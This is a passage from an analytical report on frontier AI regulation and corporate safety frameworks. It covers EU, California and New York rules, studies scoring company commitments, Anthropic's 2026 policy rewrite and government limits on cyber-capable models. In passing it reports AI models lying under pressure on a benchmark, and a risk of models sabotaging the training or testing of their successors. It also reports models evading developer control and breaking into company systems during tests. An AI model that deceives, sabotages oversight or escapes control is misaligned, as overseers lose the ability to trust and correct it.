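| Who is covered | For the safety chapter, developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above $10^{25}$ training operations | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Mainly developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
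| What companies must publish | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where needed to limit risk; the full versions go to the EU's AI Office | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 days for grave disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
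| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU sets the lowest threshold, a tenth of the American one, and has much the largest fines. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be

$$0.03 \times \$20\ \text{billion} = \$600\ \text{million},$$

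or 600 times California's limit for a single violation. A fine of $1 million would hardly trouble a company of that size, so SB 53 must rely mostly on publicity, on the attorney general's willingness to sue, and on employees. It protects staff who report catastrophic risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company, which was part of what the signatories of the right-to-warn letter had wanted in 2024.

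Europe's rules are also the only ones of the three that cover when a company should stop. Signatories of the Code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they set in advance, and in most cases they must bring in independent evaluators. As a last resort, the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. SB 53 gives California no such power. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Hochul negotiated away this ban, the strongest provision in any of the state rules, before she signed the bill, which brought it close to California's.

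Disclosure laws also let the company decide what to promise. xAI (2025) published a framework on December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect, and declared that it complied with the law. The framework quotes the law's definition of a catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

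For loss of control, xAI's stated criterion for releasing a model is that it should lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 lied in 43 percent of cases and would have passed. The criterion for biology and chemistry is stricter, and a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework but has not set any thresholds the framework must contain, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising less.

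Publication still has some value, because anyone can now read xAI's criterion and criticise it. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it had published only a draft framework and no model card. The model card for Grok 4.6, released in 2026, covered cybersecurity, biology and resistance to jailbreaks. That change was not entirely due to SB 53, since xAI had published the Grok 4 card before Newsom signed the law.

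### The political funds

The industry responded to the state laws partly by funding political groups. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in pledges. Brockman gave in a personal capacity. The organisers modelled it on Fairshake, a fund the cryptocurrency industry had used to help defeat its critics in the 2024 elections. They said they wanted a single national framework and would oppose politicians who held back American AI. Meta set up its own funds, one for California and one for state elections across the country, and promised tens of millions of dollars.

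Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Spending against one candidate can influence other legislators who are considering similar bills, because they could be targeted next. But the attacks also brought wider attention to a little-known state law, and Bores used them to raise money.

People who wanted stricter rules also turned to election spending. In November 2025 two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, announced Public First, a network to support candidates of both parties who favoured AI safeguards. They hoped to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. Anthropic's critics could argue that a leading developer also stands to gain from rules it helped to shape, a suspicion Vance had voiced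 in Paris. SB 53 gives this argument limited support, since its heaviest duties fall on companies of Anthropic's size and spare most of the smaller firms that might compete with it.

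## Studies of whether companies keep their promises

Researchers and campaigners tried to find out how well companies had kept their voluntary promises. They could not look inside the companies, so they relied on documents, most of which the companies had written themselves.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House never specified how to judge whether a company had kept its eight commitments. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published the first comprehensive study of the commitments, scoring 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on phrases in the text. The promise to guard model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

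A company earned a point only if the researchers found proof in something it had published by December 31, 2024. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, partly for fairness, since each company could then raise its score by publishing more. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement, which was high for yes-or-no questions. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

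The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's ordinary business better. If so, the scores are weak evidence that the promises changed what companies did. For example, all 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which any company selling a product has reason to do anyway.

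The companies did best on marking AI-made content, with an average score of 92 percent. That average overstates their performance, because half of them made no models that produce sound or images and so had nothing to mark. The eight that did still averaged 84 percent, which was higher than the result for any other commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their tables, apparently because they counted Palantir as meeting none of the three indicators in the summary and all three in the tables. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

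A company that scored zero here may still have had excellent security, because the score counted only what companies disclosed publicly. They had promised to protect their model weights but not to publish how they did it. Some of the signatories also develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them.

Secrecy explains only some of the low scores, though. At least one company earned the point on each of the three security questions, so companies can publish something useful. For example, a company can say that it watches for disloyal insiders without describing how. Secrecy is an even weaker explanation for the scores on outside reports of flaws, where the average was 34 percent and eight companies scored zero, because a company that offers rewards for finding weaknesses normally wants people to know about the rewards.

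### Who met the Seoul deadline

The companies' promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 was much easier to check. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, checked nine days after the summit opened and found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the commitment.

These three had failed to different degrees. Mistral had published nothing, and xAI had published only a draft. Meta had published a framework a week before the summit, so the complaint against it must have concerned the framework's content. The Midas Project also credited companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing the risks that safety experts worry about most, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their overseers.

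In March 2025, after the deadline had passed, METR counted frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. A year later, Stelling, Murray and colleagues still counted twelve in the revised version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and the six companies they listed as having published nothing were the same as before. Mistral has signed the European Code of Practice, so it may have given a framework to the EU's AI Office without publishing it. Otherwise, companies that signed in Seoul and then did nothing ended up in much the same position as DeepSeek, which never signed.

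### Scoring the text of the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit concerned with how AI companies manage risk, published an assessment of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and sorted them into four dimensions of equal weight. They scored each company on each criterion from 0 percent, if its framework did not mention the matter, to 100 percent, if it met the highest standard, and published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

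| Dimension | What a framework should set out | Median score | Score from combining the best of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which dangers the company looks for, and how it would discover new ones | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and which measurements show that a model exceeds it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Which safeguards apply, and how the company knows that they work | 21% | 54% |
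| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 20% | 75% |

One criterion under risk treatment covers how a company would notice that its safeguards were no longer good enough, and vague wording loses points. Google DeepMind relies partly on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use. In the second version of its framework, it wrote that such a case "will be updated" in light of red-teaming and changes in its view of the threats. In the third version, from September 2025, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". It also removed a list of what the monitoring would draw on, such as attempts at misuse and the results of further tests.

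The new sentence lets Google DeepMind decide what is necessary, so the company could leave a safety case unchanged for years without breaking its commitment. Under the old sentence, an outsider who learned that it had never revised a safety case could have said that it had broken the commitment. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for this reason. It still got 50 percent, and no other company scored higher.

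A single sentence like this has little effect on the total. The criterion counts for 40 percent of a group of criteria, which counts for 40 percent of a larger group, which is half of one dimension, which is a quarter of the whole:

$$0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.02.$$

A fall from 75 to 50 percent on this criterion would therefore lower a company's overall score by only half a percentage point. The low totals come from many vague or missing sentences.

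The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24 percent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, but the researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve companies would score 54 percent.

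Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their practices, often by learning from accidents. The researchers also describe their criteria as an aspiration, so 34 percent is not a failing grade in the ordinary sense. This point is most persuasive for safeguards against loss of control, where the median was 6 percent, because nobody yet knows how to build reliable ones.

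Immature science is a less persuasive explanation for gaps in governance. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company could appoint them without any scientific breakthrough. Yet only Anthropic described a dedicated executive for risk in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies did not mention internal audit. The researchers suggest that companies have failed to adopt known governance practices, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

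The scoring has other weaknesses. The researchers checked whether a framework contains a provision, not how good it is, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. They also meant to give "may" a lower score than "will", but they gave OpenAI and xAI 50 percent each on the criterion about pausing development. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at the critical level. xAI had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and only if the risk was both material and unjustifiable.

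### What would count as breaking a framework?

It is often hard to think of anything a company could do that would break its own framework. OpenAI's gives its leadership responsibility for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". Meta promises to stop work on a model only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not apply if a rival's model was already just as dangerous. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors' models.

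xAI's revisions went furthest. In its draft of February 2025 it wrote mostly of what it "would" do, and in the final version that August mostly of what it "may" do. The draft included a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, which the final version left out. In certain cases xAI was to notify law enforcement immediately, and this became "we may notify".

The draft had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version a month later no longer contained them. The order of events suggests that xAI changed the framework to fit the model. xAI may have had a good reason, such as badly chosen thresholds, but it did not explain the change.

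There are serious arguments for flexible wording. Nobody knew in 2025 which safeguards would work best on the models of 2027, so a company that committed to specific safeguards in advance might have to spend money and computing power on the wrong ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has also warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

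Stelling and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish between a framework that helps a company learn how to manage risk and one that lets outsiders hold it to account, and they think the current documents are better suited to learning. But laws such as California's SB 53 now rely on these documents for accountability, and a company that has written "may" throughout has made very few commitments it could violate.

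Flexibility also does not require silence. A company could publish its reasons with every change, and then outsiders could argue about them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July, covers much more than the text of frameworks. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, under 37 indicators, including outside testing, whistleblower protection and military work. They added answers from a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

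Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which means preparation for extreme risks from AI at or above human level. No company scored higher than a D+ in that category.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn promises to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and America, but the reviewers found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". They found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. They also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives'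 agreement.

In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. The claim about governments is a little unfair to the European Union, which already had binding rules, though it could not fine companies under them until the following month.

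The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the main limits of its method. It has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose too little. Wang and colleagues ran into the same lack of disclosure.

The institute also campaigns on AI. It organised the 2023 pause letter, and some of its indicators reflect this role. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. A company can keep every promise it has made and still lose marks on both. Several reviewers have also taken public positions, including Stuart Russell, who supported California's SB 1047. None of this makes the grades wrong, but they measure how far a company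 meets the reviewers' standards, which is not quite the same as whether it keeps its promises.

Small changes between editions mean little, because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer this time. Some of the grades for safety frameworks are also odd. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without having published a framework, largely in recognition of the Chinese regulations they operate under.

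| Company | White House commitments, evidence to 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Text of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety practice, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
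| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No published framework | F |

The percentages in the table are not comparable across columns. OpenAI's 83 percent means it had published some evidence on most of the White House commitments, while its 33 percent means its framework falls far short of what a nuclear operator might write. The order of the companies is more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three columns. Meta ranks slightly above Google DeepMind only in the assessment of wording, where it gained from describing specific threats in detail, and falls behind when reviewers also consider research and testing.

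The agreement on the top-ranked companies is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the assessments are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators and some of its evidence on safety frameworks from SaferAI, although its own reviewers did the grading.

### Whether the documents change decisions

These studies support three findings, with evidence of very different quality. It is certain that most of the leading developers have published safety frameworks, because the documents are public. It is fairly clear that the frameworks are vague where a company would have to give something up, though how bad that is depends on the standard applied. It is much harder to say whether the frameworks change what companies do.

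Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of the frameworks "uncertain". They regard the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, but found few outside checks on compliance. Most of the frameworks are recent, and companies publish little about how they apply them. There is no standard audit and no established way to check a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. Bengio and colleagues list the extent to which companies meet their voluntary commitments as a gap in the evidence.

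The best evidence that frameworks affect what companies do is still the precautionary safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI put on new models in 2025. But the companies might have added the same safeguards anyway to protect their reputations or limit their legal liability. xAI's missing thresholds are evidence in the other direction, though xAI had less of a framework to begin with.

A proper study would compare a company's internal test results with the decisions that followed, including any releases it delayed or cancelled. Researchers cannot make this comparison by scoring more published documents. The embedded evaluators who started work at OpenAI in November 2026 may be able to make it, if they see those decisions and OpenAI's rules let them publish their findings.

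## Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that dropped its best-known promise, made in 2023, to stop training or withhold any model it could not make safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic kept the safeguards it already used. It also listed stronger measures that it thinks more dangerous models will need, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

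### What changed

Anthropic now keeps one list of safety measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and another of measures it thinks every frontier developer should take. Several measures it had once promised to take on its own are now only on the second list. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, compares the old and new policies in detail.

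| | Before February 24, 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote let it lower them if a rival lacked equivalent ones | No general promise. Anthropic will delay only if it has a clear lead, or if its rivals have strong safeguards too |
| AI Safety Levels (ASLs) | Stricter levels for stronger models, though Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4 | Anthropic uses the levels only for safeguards it already has. For stronger models, developers should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely |
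| Theft of model weights by states | Anthropic would need to defend against state attackers at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic promises ASL-3 security and research into better defences |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds: a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and one that dramatically speeds up progress. At the first, Anthropic would have to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks enough | One threshold: a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case |

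Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay in a close race where one rival is careless, although a promise to pause would matter most there.

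Anthropic relaxed its threshold for automated research just as its models were approaching it. On February 10, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two old thresholds, but admitted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it removed that threshold. xAI had also dropped thresholds in 2025 after one of its models exceeded them. Anthropic behaved better than xAI, because it explained its reasons and had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, but the timing still invites suspicion.

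Anthropic also changed its list of dangers. It added sabotage by a model that has wide access inside an AI company and might interfere with the training or testing of its successors. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons and a reference to cyberattacks without explaining why.

### What stayed and what Anthropic added

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in force. It promised protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it had first applied in May 2025, for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous channel for staff complaints, and the yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

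The first addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress openly. One early goal was to launch "moonshot" research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic reported success by April 2, though the goal only required it to start the projects. A harder goal was to find ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it achieved this with an automated system in October, almost three months early, based on a comparison it ran itself.

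The second addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic has to judge how much danger remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it, whereas its system cards mostly describe a single model. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic could therefore release models it had declared dangerous, as long as it published its reasons.

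Anthropic has to bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers a highly capable model and the company has redacted so much that an outside researcher could not judge the report's conclusions. The reviewer then gets a nearly complete copy and publishes an opinion. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. In February, Anthropic thought none of its models was capable enough to require this, but it had begun trial reviews.

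### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, and had hoped to use such moments to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it was in a "zone of ambiguity", because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but nobody could show that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such a study ends.

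The second reason was political. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic saw no meaningful progress on safety at the federal level, so it could not count on a law to bind its rivals.

Finally, Anthropic doubted that any company could build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop attacks by the most capable states, and considers it "currently not possible". Meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have met its own ASL-4 requirements by defining them loosely, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

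Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it more fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would reach thresholds that required defences against states. Karnofsky saw no way to build those defences in time without a pause, possibly of several years.

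He also thinks that rigid promises can distort a company's work. The old policy pushed Anthropic to build much stronger protection against jailbreaks, but he worries that the focus on guarding model weights drew effort away from duller, more general security work. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and in *We're Not Ready*, an earlier essay on pausing, he disclosed a financial interest in the company through her. He is therefore not a disinterested judge of whether Anthropic should slow down, though his arguments may still be right.

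### Why pausing alone might backfire

Anthropic's central argument is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An example with invented numbers shows how this could leave everyone worse off.

Suppose there are only two frontier companies, Careful and Hasty. Each company's score is its commercial gain minus 100 times the probability of a disaster that would ruin both.

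| | Commercial gain (Careful / Hasty) | Chance of disaster | Score (Careful / Hasty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause until safeguards are ready | 6 / 6 | 1% | 5 / 5 |
| Both continue | 10 / 10 | 8% | 2 / 2 |
| Careful pauses, Hasty continues | 2 / 14 | 15% | −13 / −1 |

Both companies do best if both pause. But Hasty does not believe in the danger and considers only its commercial gain. If Careful pauses, Hasty can gain 14 by continuing or 6 by also pausing, so it continues. Careful's pause therefore lowers its own score from 2 to −13 and Hasty's from 2 to −1.

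The result depends heavily on the 15 percent. If $p$ is the probability of disaster when Careful pauses alone, Hasty ends up worse off than if both had continued only when

$$14 - 100p < 2, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.12.$$

The public, which would suffer the disaster but gets none of the profit in this example, is worse off whenever $p$ is above 8 percent. Now suppose Careful's pause lowered the danger to 5 percent by reducing the number of dangerous models and slowing the race. Careful would still lose money, but Hasty and the public would both gain.

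Anthropic therefore has to assume that its presence at the frontier reduces the danger more than its models increase it. It believes that a company that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing it.

The argument also assumes that a pause would not persuade anyone else. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that Careful's pause leads the government to make Hasty pause too. The pause then lowers the overall chance of disaster if

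$$0.01q + 0.15(1-q) < 0.08, \quad \text{so} \quad q > 0.5.$$

Karnofsky thinks that a pause on ambiguous evidence would mostly look like a false alarm, though he can imagine a future in which pausing alone to raise the alarm is the best option. Williams and Freund are more hopeful, and think the signal from a pause could have spurred action on the collective action problem. The example also assumes a pause long enough for Careful to lose its position. A delay of a few weeks would set it back much less.

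### Did Anthropic break its word?

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. In 2023 the company had committed to pausing training or holding back new models if its safety procedures fell behind. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said he meant only that Anthropic had stated its conditions clearly, not that it could never change them.

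Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But Karnofsky accepted that people could easily take it as a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Drake Thomas, another employee, wrote that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and called this "pretty poor judgement". Given these admissions, Anthropic seems to have broken a promise in the ordinary sense, even though it followed its own rules for changing the policy.

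The footnote from 2024 is only a partial defence, because it applied when a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, whereas Anthropic can now cross a threshold first as long as it does not have a clear lead. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost. In November 2026 Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026), but it is too early to say whether that pause will be long and costly enough to meet his test.

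Critics, including Williams and Freund, also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like Risk Reports. Other companies did retreat from promises to pause unilaterally, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added their clauses about competitors in 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, so they were not following its example. There is no clear case of a company loosening its framework because Anthropic did.

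The complaint that Anthropic grades its own work is harder to answer, because the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggested inexpensive remedies, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and a board vote before Anthropic deploys models above a certain level of capability. They also thought Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if collective action is the real problem.

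They still came to view the rewrite more positively as they studied it. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the footnote, which would have tempted it to describe its added risk as small even when it was not. They preferred a company that admits what it will not do. They also noted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This is probably the best argument for the change, because a warning system works badly if the people who run it are heavily penalized for every alarm.

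### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24, the day Anthropic published version 3.0, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. Amodei refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

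Despite the timing, the history of the rewrite suggests that Anthropic did not soften its safety policy to placate the government. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and Thomas recalls staff discussing something similar in January 2025. A wider group had been seeing drafts close to the final text for at least three months. The rewrite also did not give the department what it wanted, because the disputed limits on military use were not part of the RSP.

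The dispute could still have affected the timing, since Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently". He counts the confrontation in Anthropic's favour. He has more hope for a stand a laboratory takes now than for one it promises to take later.

### Four revisions and a threshold crossed

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and spent much of that effort on defining the threshold for automated research. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), it explained that AI must double the rate at which models improve, not merely the output of researchers. If computing power and algorithms each normally improved threefold in a year, their combined effect would be a ninefold gain. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one:

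$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81.$$

Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, narrowed the definition of the threshold. The threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This makes sense given that Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

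Other revisions changed who can check the company. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, which partly addresses the complaint that Anthropic grades itself. In July, Anthropic stopped promising the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. In version 3.1, Anthropic had also clarified that it could still pause even where its promises did not require it. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

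For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the August report and other confidential data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

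On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

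Under the old policy, a comparable finding would probably have forced Anthropic to defend its weights against states, pause, or openly use the footnote. Under the new one, Anthropic mainly has to pursue the Roadmap's goals and get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on a highly capable model. If it based its decision on future models, it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. The new policy therefore made the declaration easier, which fits Williams and Freund's point that the old one discouraged such admissions. But it also meant that crossing the threshold required little that Anthropic was not already doing.

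## Restricted releases and AI break-ins, spring to autumn 2026

When Anthropic and OpenAI first applied stricter safeguards in 2025, neither could demonstrate the danger they were guarding against. By the summer of 2026 the evidence was much stronger. New models had become so good at attacking computer systems that the American government limited their release, and several broke into the systems of real companies during tests.

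### Mythos, Fable and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a group of technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software. The model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. The decision resembled OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, except that Anthropic could cite real flaws the model had found. Anthropic does not seem to have acted under an if-then commitment, since it had removed a reference to cyberattacks from its Responsible Scaling Policy two months earlier.

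By June Anthropic was ready to sell a version of its next model, Claude Mythos 5, to everyone. This public version, Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), had filters against cyberattacks.

President Trump had meanwhile signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Under its main mechanism, as Reddy describes it in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and then design a voluntary framework around it. A developer could ask whether an unreleased model qualified and, if so, give the government access up to 30 days before release. Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a compulsory system would also need a test for when a model has become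 dangerous. Biden's order had used computing power as a rough substitute for such a test.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under a different power, the export-control rules. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person, even an employee. The law firm called the step unprecedented. Anthropic disabled both models the same day, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

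The government did not publish the letter, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities" (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied the officials.

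On June 26, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. OpenAI presented the restricted release as the best route to a wider one, but did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default.

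### Licensing without a statute

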